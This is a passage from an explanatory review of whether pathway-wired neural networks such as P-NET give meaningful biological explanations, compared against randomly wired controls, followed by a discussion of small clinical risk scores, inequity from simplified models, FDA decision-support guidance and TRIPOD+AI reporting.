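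Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the scores from shuffled labels to the structure of the network, but the data may also contribute. Shuffling the labels does not change the mutations, and a gene mutated in many tumours gives the network more to fit than a gene mutated in three, even when the labels are random. This could explain why shuffled labels came closer to the real scores than artificial inputs did. They also mention only one random labelling. If all the retrained networks used it, they would have fitted the same chance patterns, which would make their scores more alike.

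After averaging over the retrainings, the researchers subtracted these baseline scores from the real ones. In the gene layer, this left AR, the androgen receptor gene, with a strongly positive score. The score for MDM4, which P-NET's developers had tested in the laboratory, also stayed positive. TP53 was one of the top genes before the correction, but its score became negative.

The result for AR makes sense, since prostate cancer depends on male hormones. But the negative score for TP53 doesn't show that the gene is irrelevant to metastasis. Before subtracting the baseline scores from the real ones, the researchers adjusted both sets to have the same overall distribution. The differences must then average about zero, so positive scores for genes such as AR require negative scores for others. TP53 has a high baseline because it belongs to many pathways and is mutated in many cancers, so it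 can matter a great deal and still score below zero.

### The same genes in four cancers

A second experiment tested whether the correction makes the scores more specific to a disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to recognise metastatic disease in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, with between 717 and 1,668 tumours of each kind. They then compared the node scores between cancers:

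| Scores | Correlation between pairs of cancers |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| After the correction | −0.02 to 0.47 |

The correlations before the correction were so high that a researcher who studied only one of these cancers might have published a list of its key pathways without knowing that the same network would give a similar list for another cancer.

The lower correlations are harder to interpret. Suppose a node's position accounts for three-quarters of the variation in the scores and the rest is specific to each cancer. The correlation between two cancers is then 0.75, and subtracting the exact effect of position would reduce it to zero. But subtracting random noise with the same variance as the scores would also reduce it, to 0.375, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the corrected scores are more accurate. Nor should the correlation fall to zero, because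 different cancers share some causes. Averaging over 51 networks should have removed most of the noise from random seeds, so the correction probably did remove some real bias. Only an outside check on the genes and pathways could confirm that the remaining scores are right.

### Random networks in breast cancer

Unlike the first three tests, the fourth replaces the documented connections. Researchers used it on simpler models years before P-NET. Around 2010, several groups tried to predict the course of breast cancer by averaging the activity of genes that interact or belong to the same pathway. They hoped these averages would predict more accurately and more stably than single genes.

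Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Evaluation of Network and Pathway-Based Classifiers for Outcome Prediction*, compared three such methods with a simple classifier based on single genes. They used six groups of patients, always training on one and testing on another. None of the three methods predicted better than the single-gene classifier. The lists of genes they selected were also no more stable once the researchers had corrected for the lists' length. When the researchers used 25 randomised versions of the networks and pathway databases, which destroyed the biological information, the methods predicted about as well as before.

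In *Current composite-feature classification methods do not outperform simple single-genes classifiers* (2013), Staiger, Cadot and colleagues repeated their study with about 1,600 patients from 12 datasets. Again, randomising the protein networks made no difference.

Cell division allows random gene panels to predict well, and it probably explains this result too. If every group of genes already carries the signal from cell division, grouping genes by pathway can't improve on grouping them at random.

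### Fifteen pathway networks with random wiring

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied the test to neural networks. They write that they selected 20 models with public code, but two had no usable code and three lacked the necessary data, which left 15 for the comparison. They trained each model 20 times with its original wiring and 20 times with random wiring, each time on a different random 80% of the patients.

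None of the 15 models predicted significantly better with pathway wiring than with random wiring. Three of them (PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN) predicted significantly better with random wiring. The table shows these three and three of the others.

| Model | Task | Measure | Pathway wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
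| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The three results favoring random wiring are weak evidence that it works better. The 20 training sets overlap heavily, so the results are not independent and the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. Differences of 0.005 are also too small to matter in practice. MPVNN's overall score averages out large changes in both directions. Random wiring raised its C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer. MPVNN is built around a single pathway, so changing a few connections can change its predictions a lot.

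The ties are more important, although some tasks were unlikely to reveal a difference. PASNet is barely better than guessing with either wiring, and PINNet is close to perfect with both. But if pathway knowledge generally helped as much as its supporters hope, it should have produced at least a few clear wins across the 15 models.

This comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title. Both versions of each model are equally sparse, so the comparison can't show that sparsity is what makes them work. In a separate experiment with five of the models, the researchers varied the share of deleted connections from 60% to 99%. BINN and DeepKEGG each predicted significantly better at some other level of sparsity than at the one the database imposed. But the researchers chose the best level using the test data, which biases the result in its favour.

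### Ways to randomise the wiring

A network can be wired at random in more than one way, and the choice affects what the test shows. Caranzano and colleagues kept the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways for each gene. In the four-gene example from the previous section, pathway P contains genes A and B, and pathway Q contains B, C and D. Their method could put A and D in P, and A, C and D in Q. The pathways stay the same size, but B, which had two connections, now has none.

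A stricter method swaps connections in pairs. If gene A moves from pathway P to pathway Q and gene C moves from Q to P, then P contains B and C, and Q contains A, B and D. Every gene and every pathway keeps its number of connections, but which genes belong to which pathways changes. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks wired like the visual system of a fruit fly, first used plain random wiring and then adopted this stricter kind of control.

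For pathway networks, the looser method could distort the result in either direction. Databases describe well-studied genes in the most detail, and many of these are disease genes, so the original wiring favors them and random wiring removes that advantage. But random wiring also spreads the connections more evenly, which could help important genes that few researchers have studied. If the two effects cancelled out, researchers might miss a real benefit of the pathways.

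Caranzano and colleagues used one random wiring for each model in the main comparison. To check that the results did not depend on which wiring they drew, they also drew 30 random wirings for each of five models and got similar results.

### Conflicting results for P-NET

Three groups have compared P-NET with a randomly wired version of itself, and they disagree:

| Study | Patients used for testing | Result with random wiring |
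|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues (2023) | The same 102 patients for all 30 starting points | Significantly worse |
| Caranzano and colleagues (2025) | 20 different random splits | No significant difference |
| Glettig and colleagues (2026) | Ten folds | Similar |

The studies' designs may explain much of their disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues measured how much the results varied with the starting weights, and for P-NET the standard deviation was only 0.01. With 30 runs of each version, a difference of 0.01 would be highly significant, but only for those 102 patients. Testing on another 102 could easily change the result by more than 0.01. Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients as well as the starting weights, and the standard deviation was between 0.02 and 0.03. Pathway wiring may therefore have a small advantage, but it is smaller than the differences between groups of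 test patients.

Results for other networks are mixed. Fortelny and Bock shuffled the connections of their T cell network while keeping its overall structure, and the shuffled networks generally predicted worse. According to Selby and colleagues, DrugCell's developers found that it performed broadly the same as an ordinary network of the same depth and sparsity.

*HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* (Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores on four cognitive tests from the genes of 452 people. The documented connections clearly helped for two tests and less clearly for the other two. As in Pedersen and colleagues' study, the final evaluation repeated the training from different seeds but always used the same test group, here 136 people. HINN also contains fully connected branches, so some information can bypass the documented connections.

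### Do random networks find the same genes?

Developers of pathway networks recommend them mainly for their explanations, so Caranzano and colleagues also compared which genes a model rated as important with pathway wiring and with random wiring. Known tumour genes made up 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 top-ranked features with pathway wiring and 20 with random wiring. With either wiring, PINNet gave known Alzheimer's genes significantly higher scores than other genes. For two other models, the correlations between the two versions' complete rankings were 0.40 and 0.56.

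So a pathway network can find disease genes without its pathways, and finding familiar genes is no evidence that the pathways helped. The figures of 20 and 21 may not even be high. If a fifth of all the features were known tumour genes, a random selection of 100 would contain about 20.

This comparison covers only the inputs, because a gene means the same thing in both versions but a node labelled "cell cycle" means nothing once random genes feed into it. PathCNN ranks whole pathways, so the researchers had to leave it out of this part. Their results undermine the claim that pathway wiring helps to identify important genes, but they can't show whether the pathway nodes are informative.

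### The case from P-NET's developers

Glettig and colleagues, a group that includes P-NET's first author, examined the pathway nodes directly by comparing P-NET with a network that had the same architecture and number of connections, but with the connections chosen at random. The two networks were similarly accurate. They then divided each node's average importance by its standard deviation across runs, so that if two nodes had the same average, the more consistent one scored higher. P-NET had a group of nodes with very consistent importance, especially in the layers of specific pathways, and the random network did not. Glettig and colleagues conclude that the biological connections allow P-NET to identify meaningful pathways.

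This conclusion depends on whether they drew new random connections for each run, which they don't report. If they did, the inconsistency was inevitable. The same node might collect genes A and D in one run and genes B and C in the next, so there would be no reason for its importance to stay the same.

Even if every run used the same random connections, the two networks could still differ in how their connections are distributed, which affects the scores. Esser-Skala and Fortelny had already found that P-NET's scores are consistent even when the labels are shuffled and there is nothing to learn. Reactome has a few very well-connected nodes and many poorly connected ones, and the well-connected nodes get consistently high scores from their position alone. Random wiring tends to spread the connections more evenly, so fewer nodes stand out. A fairer test would keep one random wiring for all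 runs, give each node as many connections as it has in P-NET, and subtract the scores each network gives when trained on shuffled labels.

The paper also uses the Jaccard index to measure how consistently each model picked the same 20 most important genes across runs. Random forests and support vector machines were the most consistent, although their predictions were slightly less accurate. P-NET and the random sparse network were more consistent than fully connected networks but far less consistent than either of those older methods. The researchers chose a list length of 20 because it was the most sensitive for this task, so other lengths might show smaller differences. But a researcher who mainly wants a reproducible list of genes has little reason to choose a pathway network.

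### What equal accuracy implies

Comparing a pathway network with a randomly wired one tests whether the pathway network's accuracy depends on its wiring resembling the cell. Developers often argue that it does, and that the network's nodes therefore describe what happens in the cell. If the random network predicts equally well, that accuracy doesn't require the resemblance, so it can't support the explanation in this way.

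A pathway node can summarise a meaningful group of genes even if random groups would give the same prediction. Similarly, a hospital's total spending is the same whether an accountant adds up the invoices by department or in random batches, but only the department subtotals are useful to a manager.

The comparison with invoices is too generous in one respect. A department's subtotal is fixed by its invoices, while a pathway's score also depends on what the network happened to learn. Suppose that in the four-gene example, the risk of metastasis depends equally on genes A and C. A is in pathway P and C is in pathway Q, so a correct explanation would give each pathway half of the importance. Three networks could predict almost equally well:

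| Network | Genes it uses | Importance of P | Importance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway wiring | A through P, C through Q | half | half |
| Random wiring, with A and C both connected to P | A and C through P | all | none |
| Pathway wiring, when gene D closely follows A | D and C through Q | none | all |

The first explanation is right and the other two are wrong, but the networks can't be distinguished by their accuracy. The third is more worrying than the second because its wiring and labels are all correct, yet it uses D, which belongs to a different pathway, as a proxy for gene A. Retraining might reveal this if some runs used A and others used D, but if D were measured more precisely than A, every run might use D.

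### Evidence that a node deserves its name

Researchers often support an explanation by pointing out that the top nodes are already known to matter. For example, when Glettig and colleagues trained P-NET to predict TP53 mutations, two of the highest-ranked pathways were the p53-dependent response to DNA damage and the regulation of genes by TP53. It is reassuring that the network can recover a known answer. But one of the most important genes was CDKN1A, which p53 switches on, and any node that received CDKN1A's signal could have ranked highly, whatever its label.

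Fortelny and Bock's experiment shows how weak such evidence can be. Before they corrected for position, their shuffled networks ranked known T cell regulators about as highly as the real network did, even with artificial inputs that contained no information about T cells. Well-studied proteins tend to get high scores anyway because they have many documented connections. After the correction, the real network was among the best at ranking the known regulators, and the shuffled networks that did equally well were unusually similar to it. This is better evidence for the wiring than any of the P-NET results, because it concerns the hidden nodes and includes both a correction for position and a randomised control, but it covers only one well-understood process.

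Another approach tests the connections instead of the nodes. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added 100 false connections at random to a network that models signalling inside cells. They trained 50 such networks for each setting on three datasets, one simulated so the true connections were known. If the ridge penalty was strong enough, training shrank the false connections more than the documented ones. The data therefore contain some information about which connections are real, and comparing accuracy alone could miss it.

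The researchers call this test necessary but not sufficient. Random false connections are also the easiest kind to detect. A database is more likely to contain a plausible mistake, such as a link between two proteins whose levels rise and fall together but which never interact, and training could easily keep such a link.

The most direct evidence would come from measuring the pathway independently. If a node is supposed to represent p53 signalling, its value in each tumour should match p53 activity measured another way, for example from proteins in the same tissue. The match should be closer than for nodes that collect the same number of random genes, since cell division would give even those a fairly high correlation in many tumours. The match should also hold among metastatic tumours alone. Otherwise, the node might only be predicting metastasis, and match p53 activity only because that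 activity differs between metastatic and primary tumours.

An experiment could go further and change the pathway. If a drug activates p53 in cultured cells, the p53 node should respond much more than unrelated nodes. This would work for a network that uses gene activity, such as Fortelny and Bock's. They noted that other methods had missed several signalling proteins that their network ranked highly, and called this reassuring because a protein can become more active without any change in its RNA. But the other methods would also have missed these proteins if the network had been wrong about them. Measuring the proteins in stimulated cells, and blocking some high-ranked and some low-ranked ones, would show whether the network was right.

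The drug test cannot be used on the original P-NET, because the network's inputs are mutations and gene copy numbers, which a drug does not change within hours. Its nodes can represent only inherited or acquired damage to a pathway's genes, and a pathway can be highly active in a tumour even when none of its genes are damaged. Even a perfectly trained node labelled "androgen receptor signalling" would therefore measure alterations in that pathway's genes, and a doctor who read it as the pathway's current activity could be wrong about the patient.

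## Whether small models help clinicians, and what they cost

A model with only a few features has no hidden nodes to misinterpret, and a doctor can often calculate its prediction by hand. But this doesn't guarantee that people will make better decisions with it or that patients will have better outcomes.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions.

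Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can people guess what the model will predict? | They guessed best with two features and visible coefficients |
| Do they follow it on ordinary apartments? | No significant difference between two visible features and eight hidden ones |
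| Do they correct a large mistake? | In three of the four experiments, they corrected it less when they could see the coefficients |

The mistakes came from a coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, as much as 700 extra square feet would have added. Participants who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, even though seeing it should have made the mistake easier to spot. The number of features made no clear difference.

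Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and showing or hiding the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. It also made no difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model.

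When making predictions about ordinary apartments, people did better with a model than without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. They did not rely on the model more when it used few features or when they could see its coefficients.

Doctors know medicine better than these participants knew New York property, so they may notice an odd case more easily. But they also have less time and many more numbers to look at. The experiments are a good reason to test a clinical model with its intended users, but they can't show how those users will behave.

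### A six-item score for seizures

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. Continuous recording detects more seizures than a short recording but takes up equipment and specialists' time. The 2HELPS2B score helps doctors decide which patients need continuous recording.

Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues built the score in 2017 from 5,427 EEG recordings, using RiskSLIM, the integer-score method from the third section. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes its six items as the patient's history of seizures and five EEG patterns. One pattern, brief bursts of rhythmic activity, counts for two points and the other items for one each. The predicted risk of a seizure is

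risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

The predicted risk is 5% for a score of 0, 27% for a score of 2 and 50% for a score of 3. The AUC was 0.82 in the original data, and later studies validated the score in emergency and intensive care patients. The score has only six items, but five of them require someone trained to read an EEG.

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a project at three hospital sites where staff included the score in EEG reports to guide how long to keep recording.

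Whether this improves care depends partly on whether the recording itself helps patients. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, a review, describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG for 30 to 48 hours or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizure activity, but six-month mortality was similar. If about half of such patients die, a trial of this size can't rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

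Observational evidence looks more favourable. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* cites two studies, covering more than seven million hospital discharges, in which patients with continuous EEG were less likely to die in hospital. But hospitals that offer it may also provide better care in other ways, and doctors choose which patients to monitor.

The score is therefore most likely to help by reducing unnecessary recording. A trial could test this by comparing recording time and missed seizures with and without the score. Using the score to predict other outcomes would require separate evidence. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) concludes that its findings do not justify using the score alone to predict recovery or death.

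### An eight-item score for covid-19

In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, Knight and colleagues (2020) built the 4C Mortality Score from data on 35,463 adults in British hospitals. They divided measurements such as age into bands, selected features with the LASSO and converted the coefficients into points. The example patient below is fictitious.

| Item | Possible points | Example patient | Points |
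|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 to 7 | 72 years | 6 |
| Sex | 0 or 1 | male | 1 |
| Other illnesses | 0 to 2 | one | 1 |
| Breaths per minute | 0 to 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Blood oxygen | 0 or 2 | 90% | 2 |
| Consciousness | 0 or 2 | fully alert | 0 |
| Urea | 0 to 3 | 16 mmol/L | 3 |
| C-reactive protein | 0 to 2 | 120 mg/L | 2 |
| Total | 0 to 21 | | 16 |

Knight and colleagues tested the score on 22,361 patients admitted in the following weeks and found an AUC of 0.77. About 1% of patients with three points or fewer died, compared with 62% of those with 15 or more. All these patients fell ill before vaccines existed, so someone with the same score today probably has a much lower risk of dying.

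Even a score this simple can be misprinted. In November 2020, a correction to *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* changed the unit for C-reactive protein in the points table from mg/dL to mg/L. The example patient's result was 120 mg/L, which is 12 mg/dL. A doctor who converted it to match the original table would have given it no points instead of two. The total would then have been 14, which is in the next lower risk group, where about 31% of patients died.

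Hospitals routinely record all eight items, so other researchers could easily test the score. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* tested it on patients in Ontario, and *External Validation of the 4C (Coronavirus Clinical Characterization Consortium) Mortality Score* tested it on medical records from a 180-bed hospital in Rio de Janeiro. *Illness trajectory in the longer term after hospitalisation for COVID-19* used the score as a research tool to predict later death or unplanned hospital care.

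None of these studies compared patients whose doctors had the score with patients whose doctors did not, so they show how well the score predicts death but not whether using it prevents deaths.

### When fewer measurements save work

If entering one item takes ten seconds, a nurse needs 80 seconds to enter the eight items of the 4C score. The typical LASSO model in the five-database comparison had 189 features, which would take more than half an hour to enter. Of the two, a busy ward could use only the 4C score by hand.

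This advantage disappears when software reads the features from the patient's record. Crocker-Buque, Myles and colleagues (2022), in *Using ISARIC 4C mortality score to predict dynamic changes in mortality risk*, calculated the 4C score every 48 hours for up to 28 days, using data from 6,373 patients at a group of London hospitals. Once a hospital has automated the calculation, 189 diagnosis and drug codes take no more staff time than eight measurements, so the hospital has less reason to accept the lower AUC of a very small model.

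Using fewer features still saves money when the features aren't already in the patient's record, as with a panel of blood proteins or an expert's reading of an EEG. A short model is also easier to move to another hospital, because the hospital has fewer codes and units to match.

### How simplifying can create inequity

A small model gives the same prediction to patients who differ only in features it leaves out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this can reduce accuracy and harm a disadvantaged group.

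Suppose a hospital has 50 places on a rehabilitation programme and 200 candidates, half from a well-off district and half from a poor one. The programme's chance of success with each candidate depends on lung function and help at home, but not on the district itself.

| Good lung function | Help at home | Chance of success | Well-off district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 90% | 40 patients | 10 patients |
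| yes | no | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| no | yes | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| no | no | 10% | 20 | 60 |

A simplified model that uses only lung function can't distinguish among the 80 patients in the first two rows, so the hospital chooses 50 of them at random. The table compares this with three other ways of filling the places.

| Rule | Average chance of success | Expected places for the poor district |
|---|---|---|
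| Lung function only | 75% | 12.5 |
| Lung function and help at home | 90% | 10 |
| Lung function and district, to maximise success | 77% | 0 |
| As in the first row, but first admitting the ten patients from the poor district with both advantages | 76% | 15.7 |

The last rule beats the lung-function rule on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, every simplified model can be replaced by a rule that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number.

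The third rule illustrates their other theorem. Among patients with good lung function, the average chance of success is 77% in the well-off district and 70% in the poor one, because fewer patients in the poor district have help at home. A hospital that ignores help at home can therefore improve its results by favouring the well-off district. If it used both lung function and help at home, knowing the district would add nothing.

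The proofs rely on these assumptions:

- Group membership has no effect once all the relevant features are known.
- The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises with every increase in the true value. In the example it goes from 1/3 to 1, 2 and 4.
- The simplified model sorts people into sets and gives everyone in a set that set's true average. At least one set combines people with different true values.
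- Different sets don't have the same average by coincidence.

A strict limit on the number of features can even make group membership the best feature to use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an outcome that is good when at least two of three features are present. Suppose each feature is present in 90% of an advantaged group and 10% of an equally large disadvantaged group, independently within each group. Among people with one particular feature, who make up half the population, 91% have a good outcome, compared with 97% of the advantaged group. The LASSO would select group membership first because, like the inflammation marker in the second section, it is a proxy for several causes.

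### How far the argument applies to clinical scores

The theorems require more than a lower average in one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample in which the average value is 0.182 in the advantaged group and 0.174 in the disadvantaged one. But the disadvantaged group has the higher average both among people who have the more important of two features (0.825 compared with 0.72) and among people who lack it. A decision-maker who ignores the other feature therefore has no reason to favour the advantaged group.

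They also leave open whether their results extend to linear models, whose predictions need not equal the true average for the patients who receive them, so the proofs do not cover most LASSO models. But a wider version of both theorems covers any model that ignores group membership and gives each set of patients its true average. A points score qualifies if its predicted risk for each total matches the observed risk and the other assumptions hold.

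The wider version also weakens the case against small models in particular. A model with 189 features still combines patients whose true risks differ, so the theorems can apply to it too. They don't establish how large the harm is, or that adding a feature reduces it. In the rehabilitation example, adding help at home as a feature reduced the poor district's places from 12.5 to 10. The rule that gave the district more places did so by treating patients differently according to where they lived. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that institutions often do this openly to reduce disadvantage, but the law may prohibit it for other characteristics.

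Which group gains also depends on what a high score leads to. If a hospital gives scarce treatment to the patients most likely to benefit, the group with fewer high values loses places, as in the example. If it instead gives extra care to the patients at highest risk, and poorer patients are sicker, the poorer group has more of the high values, so the incentive to use group membership would work in that group's favour.

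### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The law exempts software that meets four criteria, one of which is that it lets health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The agency's latest interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but it explains what the agency expects. A short list of features helps with only some of it:

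| What the FDA recommends | Does a short list help? |
|---|---|
| State the intended users and patients, and avoid urgent decisions | No |
| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they need | Yes, there are fewer to explain |
| Describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the model, and on which patients | Only slightly |
| Show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | Yes |

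One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers state its purpose and the size of its training data but don't tell doctors which inputs it used, which ones most influenced the recommendation or whether the validation data were independent. The FDA would regulate it as a device. A list of eight coefficients would show doctors the inputs and their weights, but not whether the validation data were independent.

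The guidance also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. This advice fits the apartment experiments, where visible coefficients seemed to distract people from unusual cases.

FDA regulation of prediction software can depend more on how much time doctors have to decide than on how many features the model uses. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review an urgent recommendation. Software for the 4C score could therefore face different rules depending on whether doctors used it to plan care or to decide on immediate treatment.

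Whether the FDA treats software as a device also depends on the type of data it analyses. Software that analyses an EEG recording directly is a device, however simple its score. If a specialist reads the recording and enters the patterns, those findings may count as ordinary medical information, as a doctor's written interpretation of a heart tracing does. Software that analyses a patient's file of genetic variants is also a device, so a pathway network that used such a file would be regulated even though its nodes are named.

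### What a published model should report

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline, covers prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Under its 27-item checklist, researchers should explain how they chose the initial features and whether they removed any before building the model. They should define each feature, say how and when they measured it, and describe every step of model building, including tuning. They should also provide enough of the model for others to calculate predictions for new patients.

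A table of selected features and coefficients gives readers only a small part of what they need. For a LASSO model, they also need the full list of candidate features, the units and standardisation, the rule for choosing λ and the intercept. A small model has a short formula, but the process that produced it can take as long to describe as a large model's. The reporting items on feature selection also don't require selection frequencies, so researchers can satisfy them without testing whether the same features would be selected in another sample.
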